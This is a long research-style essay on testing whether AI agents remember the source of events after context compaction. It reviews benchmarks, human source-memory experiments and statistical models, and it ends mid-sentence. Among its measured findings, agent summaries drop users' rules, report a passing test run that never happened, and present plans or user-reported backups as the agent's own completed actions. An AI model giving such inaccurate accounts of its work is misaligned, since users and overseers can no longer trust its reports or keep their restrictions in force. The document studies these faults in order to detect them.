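A more direct way to test a summary is to grade it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to write summaries, with task success as the only reward. They then had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 0 to 5 on five dimensions:

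- whether the summary keeps the task's requirements
- whether it records the current state of the files, tests and completed work accurately
- whether it keeps past failures and rejected approaches
- whether its next steps are correct and specific
- whether it helps the agent continue without repeating work

The average grade was 3.52 for the agent trained with compaction and 3.30 for the one trained without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement may be very small.

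Some faults in the weaker summaries were close to source errors. One summary reported an old database failure as the current test result, although a later run had succeeded, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed. Other summaries presented temporary debugging choices as the final solution. A judge using this rubric should mark down a false "tests pass" for misstating the current state. But a summary that presents a backup reported by the user as the agent's own action could still receive top grades, because it describes the same state of the files.

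Salle and colleagues measured whether instructions survive compaction. They ran four models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on three benchmarks with long tasks. In one, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The prompt forbids copying the original program or using the internet, and it requires an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, which OpenCode doesn't keep, so they survive only if every summary repeats them.

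The summaries often omitted some of the three rules, even though the compaction prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The average across models rose from 0.92 missing rules at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code, in which they identified 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 19 percent of these, or 24.5 percent according to a second judge model. The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

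| What the user specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

A missing instruction is a failure of item memory. The study doesn't test whether the surviving instructions are still attributed to the user. A summary might say "avoiding internet access for now", which keeps most of the content but makes the rule sound like the agent's own choice. An agent needs permission to drop a user's rule, but not to reverse its own choice.

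### Why files can hide source errors

GPT-5.3-Codex lost nearly all the rules, yet its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly the same whether it compacted often or rarely. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes, no user gives new instructions, and the agent's progress is on disk. In their view, compaction keeps what the agent needs to continue, and the agent needs the rules only to continue correctly.

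Chen and colleagues measured how much the files contribute. On some runs they gave the agent only the task and the files as they stood at the interruption, without the history or a summary. For coding tasks they also tried the unedited files. The number of remaining actions was the same in every condition.

| Task success when the interruption came at | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
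| Coding, edited files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, edited files and summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Web research, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Web research, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

When interrupted at the earliest point, coding agents did no better on average with a summary than with the files alone. Even when interrupted at the latest point, agents without a summary finished 71.9 percent of the coding tasks. In web research, where no files record the agent's progress, a summary added at least 26 percentage points at every interruption point. Success on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate, and even weaker evidence that it keeps the sources.

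In the worked example, suppose that after compaction the agent believes the user edited the time-zone setting. The edit is in the file whoever made it, and the tests give the same result. If the agent believes the tests have passed, it can check by running them again. But no file records whether the user approved the deployment or whether anyone checked the backup. A mistake about these affects a benchmark score only if the task includes something the agent can damage, such as a live database.

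Failed runs are also ambiguous about what the agent remembered. In CompAct-Bench, the agent repeated finished work in 54.8 percent of the failed runs that gave it the opportunity. It may have had no memory of the work, or it may have remembered the work but not that it was finished. Distinguishing these cases requires separate estimates of item memory and source memory.

### Tests that come closer to source memory

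**Speaker attribution.** In a group chat, an agent often can't answer a question without knowing who said what. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish the person who provides information from the person it concerns. In "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice is the source and the statement is about Bob. If an agent stores only "Bob has agreed", it loses the fact that this was Alice's belief, and with it the reason to check with Bob. Their system, SpeakerMem-R1, keeps every message with its speaker and links each derived record to the messages it came from.

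They tested it on three group-chat benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best general-purpose method |
|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | 47.9% | 44.6% |
| SocialMemBench | 69.2% | 56.8% |
| EverMemBench | 61.9% | 52.5% |

The imaginary agent would fail some of these questions, so the benchmarks measure part of source memory. But they score final answers and don't separate mistakes about speakers from other mistakes. The questions are also about what people in the chat said, so they test memory of who reported something and leave out the agent's own actions and plans.

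**An agent's own experience.** In EMemBench, an agent plays a text adventure or a survival game and then answers about 80 questions on what happened. A program generates the questions and answers from the log of that game. One example is "What was the action 4 steps before the first step whose action is SLEEP?" The agent has to remember what it did itself, which the conversation benchmarks don't test.

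The benchmark also has adversarial questions about events that never happened, such as "At which step did you first collect diamond?" for an agent that never found any. An agent that remembers its plan to collect diamond as an action will name a step, but an agent that is guessing might too, and both get the same score. The log includes the agent's reasons for its actions, so a tester could identify which diamonds it had planned to collect and ask about those separately.

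Testers also need to consider scores on adversarial questions together with scores on simple questions about real events. In the text games, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 handled 46.9 percent of adversarial questions correctly when it worked directly from its context and 92.1 percent when it used Mem0. But with Mem0, its accuracy on simple questions about real events fell from 76.7 to 43.4 percent. A model that declined to answer more often would produce this pattern even if its memory had not improved.

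**Evidence tracing.** MemDerive requires a system to cite the records behind its answer. Its histories consist of short records with identifiers, and a program computes the correct answer and the smallest sets of records that support it. One question is how many of Vera's business trips went outside her home country. The answer depends on a staff record of where she works, several hotel bookings and a later change to one booking. A chat message saying that she is "abroad more than at her desk" sounds relevant but isn't evidence for the answer. A system that gives the right number but cites the chat message loses credit for the citation.

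Citation scoring is close to source attribution because the citation identifies the event a belief came from, but it doesn't test whether the agent knows what kind of event that was. The histories contain bookings, staff records and messages, which all reach the system from outside. If they also contained the agent's own actions and plans, a tester could use the label of each cited record to check whether the agent had cited a plan as evidence that something was done. MemDerive tests memory systems without compaction, while REMORY applies citation scoring after compaction.

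MemDerive also shows a practical problem with losing the record that a fact was inferred. Gao and colleagues found that memory systems updated 82.4 percent of answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41.1 percent when the change followed indirectly from other facts. They recommend storing each derived fact with a record of what it depends on. Without that record, nothing indicates which conclusions to reconsider when a premise changes.

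Wang and colleagues surveyed 26 benchmarks and datasets and rated which parts of an agent's provenance each one evaluates, from the evidence the agent received to the actions it took. None evaluates the complete chain. They found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and they warn that their tables may omit some existing benchmarks. They also did the ratings without an independent second rater.

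### What each test can detect

| Test | What it scores | Source errors it can detect | Source errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, answerable questions | Final answer | Confused speakers, if this changes the answer | How the agent learned a correct fact |
| LoCoMo, adversarial questions | Whether the agent rejects a false premise | One speaker's experience credited to the other | Confusion between actions, inferences and plans |
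| LongMemEval, BEAM and MemoryAgentBench | Final answer, often the latest version of a fact | Few, and only through a wrong answer | The agent's own actions and plans |
| Group-chat benchmarks | Final answer | Confused speakers, if this changes the answer | The agent's own actions and plans |
| EMemBench | Answers about the agent's own game | An action the agent never took | Whether the false memory began as a plan or a guess |
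| MemDerive | Answer and cited records | A belief based on the wrong record | Whether a record describes an action, a report or a plan |
| CompAct-Bench, task success | Completed tasks | Errors that stop the agent from finishing | Errors that the agent can repair from its files |
| CompAct-Bench, error labels | Faults in the summary | A hypothesis stated as settled; pending work stated as done | Who performed an action |
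| CompactionRL rubric | Five grades for the summary | Pending work stated as done | A user's report presented as the agent's own check |
| Rule counts by Salle and colleagues | Instructions missing from the summary | None directly | A user's rule presented as the agent's own choice |

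## Human source-memory experiments and their adaptation to agents

Most of the tests above detect a source error only when it leads to a wrong answer or a failed task. Psychologists instead ask people directly where a memory came from, and most of their experiments share one design. In the study phase, participants encounter items from at least two sources. They might perform some actions and imagine others, or see some objects in a picture and read about others. After a delay, often filled with an unrelated task to prevent rehearsal, they are tested on a mix of old and new items. For each item, they say whether it is old and, if so, where it came from.

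The new items serve as lures. If a participant claims to have performed 30 percent of the actions they only imagined and 25 percent of the lures, many of their claims about the imagined actions could be guesses rather than source errors.

Careful experimenters also counterbalance the items, meaning they rotate them between sources. If half of the participants break a toothpick and the other half imagine breaking one, a difference in their answers can't be due to the toothpick itself. Agent benchmarks usually don't counterbalance their histories, so an agent can do well by answering "performed" for every test run and "reported" for every approval.

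### Imagined and intended actions

R. E. Anderson found in 1984 that people confused memories of tracing a pattern with memories of imagining tracing it more often than with memories of only looking at a pattern. For an agent, the equivalent of imagining the action would be a plan that spells out the exact command, which may resemble a record of the action more than a brief "deploy later" does.

In *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), Goff and Roediger varied how often people imagined an action. In the first session, participants heard simple statements such as "Break the toothpick", and in some conditions they also performed the action or imagined performing it. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined both old and new actions one, three or five times. In the test, they had to identify which statements came from the first session and say whether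 they had performed each action, imagined it or only heard it.

The more often participants had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they remembered performing it in the first, even when the first session hadn't included it. They mistook imagining for doing and also assigned the imagined action to the wrong session. Agents have plenty of opportunity to make a similar error, since many rewrite their to-do list every few steps and so repeat the same intention many times before acting on it.

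Imagining an action just once can lead people to falsely remember that it was performed. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus and performed or imagined various actions, or watched or imagined the experimenter performing them. Two weeks later, some participants remembered imagined actions as having been performed. This happened even for bizarre actions, such as the proposal in the title.

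Mammarella, Fairfield and Cornoldi (2007), in *Reality monitoring and resistance to forgetting under short delay intervals*, tested people's memory for performed and imagined actions after delays of an hour to a week. Overall, recognition and the ability to tell performed actions from imagined ones declined at similar rates. A test for agents should therefore measure both recognition and source attribution, and not assume that compaction mainly affects source attribution.

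Research on output monitoring is closer to an agent's plans than experiments that ask people to imagine actions, because it concerns actions people intend to perform. Koriat and Ben-Zur (1988), in *Remembering that I did it*, define output monitoring as judging that a planned act has been performed. People can mark an act as complete when they finish it, or judge afterwards whether they did it. An agent that ticks off an item in its to-do list uses the first method. After compaction, it may be able to use only the second, with the summary as its evidence.

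Koriat and Ben-Zur list three results of poor output monitoring: people fail to perform an act, repeat it, or check whether they have done it. An agent can often check with little effort, and repeating a test run is harmless, but repeating a payment or skipping a backup is not.

In *Telling the Same Story Twice*, Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer (1988) had younger and older adults recall a list of words in any order. The older participants recalled fewer words but were more likely to say the same word twice. Saying a word is an action, so a repetition suggests that the person has lost track of having done it. A tester can measure the same kind of error in an agent, without asking any source questions, by using its log to count the finished steps that the agent repeats.

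Laboratory studies often find that people monitor their own actions well, although in daily life they forget having done things or doubt that they did. Koriat, Ben-Zur and Druch (1991), in *The contextualization of input and output events in memory*, tried to explain this by separating memory for an event from memory for its context. They found that people remembered better that a task had occurred if they had done it themselves than if someone else had, but remembered its context worse. For example, someone may know that they take their medication but not whether they took it this morning. Similarly, an agent that has run the tests before and plans to run them again could answer yes to "Did you run the tests?" without knowing whether a particular run happened, so the probe has to identify the run.

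In *Investigating the output monitoring component of event-based prospective memory performance* (2002), people had to carry out an intention when a particular event occurred. They were less likely to forget that they had done so if the response was more elaborate, and more likely to forget if the context had changed. Another experiment, which also recorded brain activity, compared actions that participants completed with actions that the experimenters interrupted. Participants recalled completed actions better, and when they made errors, they tended to remember interrupted actions as performed. This experiment resembles compaction in the middle of a task more closely than any of the imagination experiments do.

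### Suggested and inferred events

A witness to an accident may read a newspaper report that gets a detail wrong and later remember seeing that detail. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two experiments, published by Lindsay and Johnson in 1989, that showed how much this error depends on the question asked. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. For half of them, the text mentioned objects not in the picture.

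Half of the participants in each group then answered yes or no when asked if each item had been in the picture. The others said whether each item had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. With yes/no questions, participants who had read the misleading text more often claimed that the suggested objects were in the picture. With source questions, this effect disappeared.

The instructions could have produced this result. A participant might have agreed that an object was "present in the picture" because they trusted the text, while knowing they had only read about it. The instructions for the source test also mentioned items that appeared only in the text, which may have served as a warning. Lindsay and Johnson got the same result in a second experiment, in which they asked the yes/no group whether they remembered seeing each item and removed the possible warning from the other group's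 instructions.

Nuest repeated the experiment with a one-week delay, in case the original delay was too short for people to forget the source. The source questions still prevented the effect. In *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, 128 older adults showed the same pattern. But in other experiments, source questions only reduced the errors, and explicitly warning participants that the experimenter was trying to trick them reduced the errors further.

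A source probe may overestimate how well an agent monitors sources while it works, because the question itself could prompt the agent to consider alternatives it would otherwise ignore. A tester can measure this effect by asking one copy of the agent a yes/no question, such as "Had the tests passed after the change?", and asking another copy for the source.

The picture and the text also have close equivalents in an agent's trace. An agent might read a log that lists two failed tests and then a support ticket that mentions a third. Both sources report failures, so the tester would offer "log", "ticket", "both" and "neither" as answers.

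In 2001, Sharon Hannigan and Mark Reinitz showed people slides of everyday routines, such as a trip to the supermarket. In one slide, a woman picked up oranges from the floor. Participants later tended to remember a slide they had not seen, in which she pulled an orange from the bottom of the stack. They had apparently inferred what caused the mess and then remembered the inference as something they saw.

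Participants falsely remembered causes they had inferred from effects, but not the reverse. Those who saw the woman pull out the orange did not falsely remember the oranges on the floor. The error became more common as the delay grew from 20 minutes to one day and then two. Agents that debug software also spend much of their time reasoning from effect to cause, starting with a failed test. In the worked example, the time-zone setting corresponds to the unseen cause, the woman pulling out the orange.

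Hannigan and Reinitz later tested whether people also carry such inferences over from one event to a similar one. They showed 144 students eight routines, two of each kind, with different actors in different places. Students who had seen oranges on the floor of one supermarket were somewhat more likely to remember the cause in the other supermarket than students who had seen no oranges on any floor. The effect was weaker than within one supermarket, and the average rating stayed on the "new" side of the scale. In a separate experiment with objects, students could misremember a vase from one restaurant as having been in the other, but not as having been in someone's morning routine.

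An agent that repairs two similar services in one session may be more likely to confuse the sources of its memories than one that repairs a service and then writes a report. A test with only dissimilar tasks could miss this kind of confusion.

### Traces with rotated sources

To counterbalance an agent test, the tester needs several versions of one scenario in which the same content appears under different sources. The following scheme uses five events that could plausibly occur during the repair of a web service:

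| Version | Database backup | Service restart | Cache clearing | Certificate renewal | Library update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | performed | reported | inferred | planned | absent |
| 2 | reported | inferred | planned | absent | performed |
| 3 | inferred | planned | absent | performed | reported |
| 4 | planned | absent | performed | reported | inferred |
| 5 | absent | performed | reported | inferred | planned |

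Across the five versions, each event is paired with each source once and serves as a lure once. An agent that ignores its history and always answers "performed" for backups is therefore right in one version out of five. The same is true of any other fixed answer, so guessing from plausibility scores 20 percent.

The tester creates the versions by changing the user's messages and the state of the machine. For the service restart, these would be:

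- **Performed:** the user asks for a restart and the agent carries it out.
- **Reported:** the user mentions that a colleague restarted the service this morning.
- **Inferred:** a status command shows that the service has been running for four minutes, and the agent concludes that someone restarted it.
- **Planned:** the user asks for a restart after the other repairs, and compaction begins once the agent has stated this intention but before it acts.
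- **Absent:** nothing in the session concerns a restart.

The inferred version follows Hannigan and Reinitz in showing the agent an effect without its cause. It is the hardest version to produce, because the agent may not draw the conclusion or may not write it down. The tester therefore has to label each finished trace by the rules given earlier, regardless of the intended source, and run more sessions until every cell of the scheme is full. The results should include the number of discarded runs, because keeping only runs with clearly stated conclusions may leave traces that are easier to summarise than ordinary ones.

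Writing the traces by hand would avoid the discarded runs, but the agent would answer questions about actions it never took, as in the fixed histories that Li, Zhu and colleagues criticised. This may matter less for a model than for a person, since a model's only memory of a session is its text. The bigger risk is that hand-written reasoning is tidier than a model's own, which would make the compressor's task unrealistically easy.

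The human experiments suggest further variations, such as having the agent restate a plan one, three or five times before compaction, as in Goff and Roediger's second session, or putting two similar repairs in one trace. Neither has an established effect on agents. A tester who expects either to matter should vary it deliberately, because otherwise it will differ between traces by accident.

### From the trace to the answer

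Once the traces exist, the test has six steps:

1. Save the full trace, including the reasoning, before any compaction.
2. Compact with the agent's usual compressor and prompt, and don't mention the coming questions to the compressor.
3. Give the agent further work that doesn't touch the tested events, then compact again. Save a copy of the agent after the first, third and tenth compaction.
4. Switch off tools, file access and any search through earlier sessions.
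5. Ask each copy one source question, with "never occurred" among the answers.
6. Score each answer against the saved trace.

Step 3 replaces the delay in the human experiments, because a summary can change with each compaction but not with time alone. The further work gives the compressor new material to fit in, much as a vocabulary test fills the delay for human participants. Ten compactions is not extreme, since some of the runs by Salle and colleagues had more.

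Step 4 deliberately makes the agent's situation unnatural. A good agent that isn't sure whether it edited a file should check the file or the version history. In a memory test, however, a correct answer found that way shows only that the evidence was still on disk. If the software normally keeps some of the user's messages word for word, as Codex does, those messages should stay, because they are part of what compaction leaves the agent.

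The tester should also ask the model every question without any trace or summary. With the rotated scheme, the model should then score about 20 percent. A higher score means that something in the wording points to the answer.

### Six probes for the worked example

Each probe uses the same question: "When the most recent summary was written, how had the following entered the session?" The possible answers are:

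- You had carried it out.
- The user, a tool or another agent had reported it.
- You had concluded it yourself.
- You had planned it but not carried it out.
- It had never occurred in the session, even as a report, conclusion or plan.

The last answer needs the extra words because a deployment that was only planned also never occurred in the ordinary sense. Without them, an agent with a perfect memory could choose the wrong option.

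The summary in the worked example was "Backup taken, time-zone bug fixed, tests pass, ready to deploy." After reading it, the agent gets one of these probes:

| Probe | Correct answer | What the summary suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A backup of the database | Reported, by the user | Performed |
| A run of the test suite before the time-zone setting changed | Performed | Nothing direct |
| The time-zone setting as the cause of the test failures | Inferred | An established fact, from no particular source |
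| A change to the time-zone setting | Performed | Performed |
| A run of the test suite after the time-zone setting changed | Planned | Performed |
| A restart of the web service | Never occurred | Never occurred |

The probes are noun phrases because a full sentence tends to reveal the source. "Did you back up the database?" makes the backup sound like the agent's own action, and "the backup that the user mentioned" contains the answer. "A backup of the database" fits all five versions of the event. The two probes about the test suite differ by one word, so an agent can't tell them apart by their style.

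An agent can answer correctly by guessing rather than remembering. The summary has no record of the first test run, but an agent could still guess that it ran the tests before it changed a setting, because repairs usually follow that order. Estimating how many correct answers are guesses requires the statistical models in the next section.

In the fifth probe, the false statement "tests pass" came from the compressor. The answer "performed" therefore counts as a joint error of the agent and the compressor, and separating how much each contributed requires a further comparison.

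If the tester asked all six questions in one conversation, some would help the agent answer others. The fifth reveals that the time-zone setting changed, which is most of the answer to the fourth. The tester should therefore put each question to a separate copy of the agent. If the agent answers "reported", the tester can then ask who reported it and score that answer separately.

The order of the answers has to vary too. In the word-pair experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, models sometimes failed to copy a word they had been given, and the order of the two answer options changed the odds of failure by a factor of 1.4. If a model favours the first option and "performed" always comes first, the model will appear to have a tendency to say it performed actions. With five answers, five rotations are enough to put every answer in every position equally often.

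### What does not carry over from people

An agent can read its entire summary while it answers, whereas people have to retrieve a memory and may fail one minute and succeed the next. The agent can also compare entries and rule out possibilities, for example by noticing that a list of completed work doesn't mention a restart. A wrong answer therefore means that the summary doesn't contain the source or that the agent misread it, rather than that the agent forgot as a person would.

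People's accuracy in source-memory tests tends to fall as the delay grows. An agent's accuracy may instead stay level over many compactions and then drop when the compressor shortens "user reports a backup" to "backup taken". Averaging over many traces can make these sudden drops look like a smooth forgetting curve, so testers should also record the compaction at which each source disappears.

**Wording can reveal the source.** Unlike a human memory, a summary can carry an explicit label such as "the user says". Nearly any capable model should then pass the probe by reading the label. The result is still useful, because a developer would want an agent that can do this. But a high score depends more on the compressor's writing than on the agent's judgement.

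Verb forms can have the same effect, but less reliably. "To do: restart" marks a plan, while "restart" in a bare list could be an action, a plan or a request. To measure how an agent infers the source without an explicit label, testers need to score explicitly labeled entries separately.

Answering one question can influence a person's later answers, so psychologists have to test different conditions on different people or accept that influence. An agent can be copied, so researchers can start every copy from an identical state and vary the probes, answer order or number of compactions. This allows much cleaner comparisons than human experiments do.

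Theories of human source memory rely on perceptual detail, such as the sights and sounds that help people tell real events from imagined ones. An agent's plan and its action are both text and lack these cues, and the plan may be more detailed than the record of the action. For example, a deployment plan can list every command and expected output, while the tool's entire reply is "done". The source-monitoring framework might then predict that agents confuse plans with actions more often than people confuse imagined events with real ones, or it might not apply to agents at all.

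Findings about how people remember their own actions may not apply to agents either. People may remember breaking a toothpick partly because they moved their hands and felt it snap. An agent has no comparable physical experience, and what it keeps after compaction depends on the software. Codex agents, for example, could remember what the user reported better than their own actions. Testers can use the design of the human experiments without expecting the same results.

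### Probes from one trace are not independent

A second question about the same summary adds less information than a question about a new one, because answers from the same trace tend to be right or wrong together. A compressor that drops the words "user reports" from one entry will probably drop them from others, and an agent that favours "performed" will do so in every answer. Five hundred answers from a hundred traces therefore provide less information than five hundred answers from separate traces.

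*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case of correlated answers within traces. A compressed version of Gemma 3 27B, one of the six models tested, had to identify words that it had generated itself. Without feedback, it got every such word wrong in 376 of 400 traces and every one right in the other 24. Each trace had five or ten of these words, for a total of 3,000 answers, but the model in effect gave one answer per trace. Treating the 3,000 answers as independent would make the standard error nearly three times too small. The paper avoids this by treating each trace as one participant in some analyses and allowing for differences between traces in others.

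Most cases will be less extreme, and a standard formula shows how much information is left. Let m be the number of probes per trace, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between answers from the same trace, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. The design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by this number. With six probes per trace and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2, so 600 answers are worth 300 independent ones. The table shows what happens when the tester doubles either the probes or the traces:

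| Correlation within a trace | 100 traces, 6 probes each | 100 traces, 12 probes each | 200 traces, 6 probes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 171 | 185 | 343 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Adding traces is nearly always more useful than adding probes, although traces take more resources to generate. Repeated runs on the same trace don't replace additional traces. Asking twenty copies of an agent the same question about the same summary shows only how consistently the model reads that one summary. Generating ten summaries of one trace shows how much the compressor varies, but not how it would handle a different session.

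The five versions of a scenario also share a task and much of their text, so the safest approach is to treat the whole scenario as the cluster. A tester can do this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws scenarios at random with all their answers and recalculates the result. The spread of these results shows the uncertainty. A hundred traces from twenty scenarios give a much better estimate of it than a hundred from two, because two scenarios are too few to estimate how much scenarios differ.

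The correlation is an advantage when the tester compares two conditions on the same traces. If copies of each agent answer the same probes after one compaction and after ten, an unusually easy trace will raise both scores, so its easiness will largely cancel out in the difference. The tester should calculate the difference for each trace, then average the differences. Using a separate set of traces for each condition would require more traces to detect the same effect.

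Sample size also depends on which error the tester wants to measure. Suppose the tester wants to know how often an agent remembers a planned action as performed, and expects a rate of about 20 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus five points requires about 246 independent answers. The rotated scheme has only one planned event per trace, so the test needs at least 246 traces, or about fifty scenarios with five versions each. Probes about other events, such as backups that the user reported or restarts that never occurred, don't narrow the interval. Putting two planned events in each trace would reduce the number of traces to about 148 if their answers correlate at 0.2, but any correlation between versions of a scenario would raise it.

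## Separating source memory from recognition and guessing

Once the agents have answered, the tester counts how often events from each source received each answer. These counts form a confusion table, with a row for each true source and a column for each answer. Suppose a tester skips the rotation of sources and takes 100 probes from ordinary traces, in which the agent performed 80 of the events and only planned the other 20:

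| True source | Answered "performed" | Answered "planned" |
|---|---|---|
| Performed | 80 | 0 |
| Planned | 20 | 0 |

If 80 percent of the events come from one source, an agent that always names that source will be right 80 percent of the time, even without reading the summary. An agent that remembers the source of half the events and guesses evenly between the two possible sources for the rest would average only 75 percent.

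Rotating the sources removes this advantage from the overall score but not from the separate rows. An agent that tends to answer "performed" will still do well on performed events and badly on planned ones. A second invented agent, tested on 1,000 performed events, 1,000 planned events and 1,000 lures, shows the problem:

| True source | "Performed" | "Planned" | "Never occurred" |
|---|---|---|---|
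| Performed | 752 | 88 | 160 |
| Planned | 352 | 488 | 160 |
| Lure | 32 | 8 | 960 |

This agent's source memory is equally good for its actions and its plans. It appears to remember its actions much better only because of how it guesses.

### Two raw scores

*Does sleep benefit source memory?* (Berres, Erdfelder and Kuhlmann, 2024) defines two scores that psychologists have often used to summarise such tables. One is the source identification measure (SIM), the share of all old events, including those the participant calls new, that receive the correct source. The second agent's SIM is 1,240 out of 2,000, or 62 percent.

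The average conditional source identification measure (ACSIM) uses only the old events that the participant calls old. It is the share of these events attributed to the correct source, calculated for each source and then averaged. The agent called 840 performed events old and attributed 752 of them to the correct source, or 89.5 percent. It also called 840 planned events old and attributed 488 correctly, or 58.1 percent. Its ACSIM is therefore 73.8 percent.

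SIM mixes source memory with item memory, because failing to recognise an event counts as a source error. Suppose further compaction halves the number of events the agent recognises, but the agent still remembers the source of half the events it recognises. SIM then falls from 62 to 36 percent, although source memory for recognised events hasn't changed.

ACSIM is better in this respect. It gives both sources equal weight, so an agent that always answers "performed" gets 50 percent however many events it performed. But Murnane and Bayen showed in 1996 that ACSIM can still depend on item memory and guessing. Some events count as recognised only because the agent guessed that they were old, and it can only guess their source too. In the same example, ACSIM falls from 73.8 to 69.2 percent when the agent recognises half as many events. If the agent also calls unrecognised events old 80 percent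 of the time instead of 20, ACSIM falls further, to 61.4 percent.

A preference for one answer can also change ACSIM when source memory is better for one source than for the other. For example, an agent might recognise every event but remember the source of 70 percent of its actions and only 30 percent of its plans. If it guesses "performed" 20 percent of the time when unsure, ACSIM is 81 percent. If it guesses "performed" 80 percent of the time, ACSIM is 69 percent. A tester who compared two prompts by ACSIM could therefore mistake a change in guessing for a change in memory.

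Bröder and Meiser (2007), in *Measuring Source Memory*, reviewed these problems and recommended statistical models that estimate each process separately.

### The model, branch by branch

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, introduced a family of such models. A multinomial processing tree describes the ways in which a participant can arrive at each answer. Each branch has a probability, and the tester looks for the probabilities that best reproduce the confusion table. The version that Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published in 1996 is now among the most widely used. It has five kinds of parameter:

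- **D** is the probability of recognising an old event as old, or a lure as new.
- **d** is the probability of remembering the source of a recognised event.
- **a** is the probability of guessing "performed" for a recognised event whose source the agent doesn't remember.
- **b** is the probability of guessing that an unrecognised event is old.
- **g** is the probability of guessing "performed" for an event that the agent has only guessed to be old.

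The model is called "two-high-threshold" because it treats recognition as all or nothing, with one threshold for detecting old events and another for detecting lures. In this model, an agent calls a lure old only when it is guessing.

The second agent has D = 0.8, d = 0.5, b = 0.2, and a = g = 0.8. These values apply to both sources, and it also detects lures with probability 0.8. An old event can follow six paths:

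| Path | Probability | Answer if performed | Answer if planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, source remembered | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.400 | "Performed" | "Planned" |
| Recognised, source guessed as "performed" | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.320 | "Performed" | "Performed" |
| Recognised, source guessed as "planned" | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.080 | "Planned" | "Planned" |
| Unrecognised, guessed old and "performed" | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | "Performed" | "Performed" |
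| Unrecognised, guessed old and "planned" | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | "Planned" | "Planned" |
| Unrecognised, guessed new | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160 | "Never occurred" | "Never occurred" |

Only the first path depends on source memory, and it has the same probability for both kinds of event. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.400 + 0.320 + 0.032, or 75.2 percent, for performed events and 0.400 + 0.080 + 0.008, or 48.8 percent, for planned events.

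If D and d are the same for both sources, a tester can also calculate them from the table by hand. The agent called 84 percent of old events and 4 percent of lures old, and the difference, 0.8, is D. It answered "performed" for 75.2 percent of performed events and 35.2 percent of planned ones. Guessing contributes equally to both figures, so their difference, 0.4, is D × d. Dividing by D gives d = 0.5.

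An experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2022) shows how far raw scores can mislead. In it, 93 people saw product statements labelled as coming from either advertising or a trustworthy testing institute. Advertising made up 25 percent of the statements for one group and 75 percent for the other. The participants then had to identify the source of each statement when it appeared among new ones.

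| Estimate | 25% advertising | 75% advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Statement recognition, D | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Source memory, d | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Guessing "advertising" for recognised statements, a | 0.49 | 0.78 |

These estimates imply that the first group correctly attributed about 52 percent of trustworthy statements and the second group about 41 percent. According to the model, the second group had better source memory but guessed "advertising" far more often, which makes its memory for that source seem worse in the raw scores.

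The estimates also show why a tester can't assume that guesses match the proportions in the trace. In the first group, people guessed "advertising" for about half of the recognised statements whose source they had forgotten, although it was the source of only a quarter. Bell and colleagues attribute this to scepticism about advertising. An agent might similarly guess "performed" more or less often than its record justifies.

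### Two, three and four sources

The full model for two sources has a separate D for performed events, planned events and lures, and a separate d for each source. With a, b and g, that makes eight parameters. But the confusion table has only six free proportions, because the three in each row must add up to 100 percent. Many sets of parameter values therefore fit the table equally well, so the tester has to assume that some parameters are equal.

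The choice of assumption can decide the result. In an experiment in *Adaptive memory*, people judged words by their relevance either to surviving in the grasslands or to moving to a foreign country. Later, they had to say whether they had judged each word and, if so, for which purpose. One group gave these answers:

| Type of word | "Survival" | "Moving" | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged for survival | 70% | 11% | 19% |
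| Judged for moving | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| New | 7% | 8% | 85% |

If source memory (d) is the same for survival and moving words, the table implies that d is about 0.66 and that people guessed "survival" for 79 percent of the recognised words whose source they had forgotten. If people instead guessed the same way for recognised and unrecognised words, the bias disappears, but d is about 0.86 for survival words and 0.42 for moving words. Both versions reproduce all nine percentages in the table, so no further analysis of them can determine whether the participants had a memory advantage or a guessing bias.

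A third source helps because it adds more data than parameters. In their second experiment, Bell and colleagues included statements without a label. The model then had twelve parameters and twelve free proportions per group, and it required only the assumption that people detected unlabelled and new statements equally well. They could therefore test whether source memory was the same for advertising and the trustworthy institute, which they had to assume in the first experiment. The data were compatible with equal source memory.

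For agents, the model needs four sources. An agent that remembers the source gives the right answer, as before. If it doesn't, it guesses among four answers, so a and g each become a set of four probabilities that add up to 1. For example, the probability that the agent calls a planned event performed is

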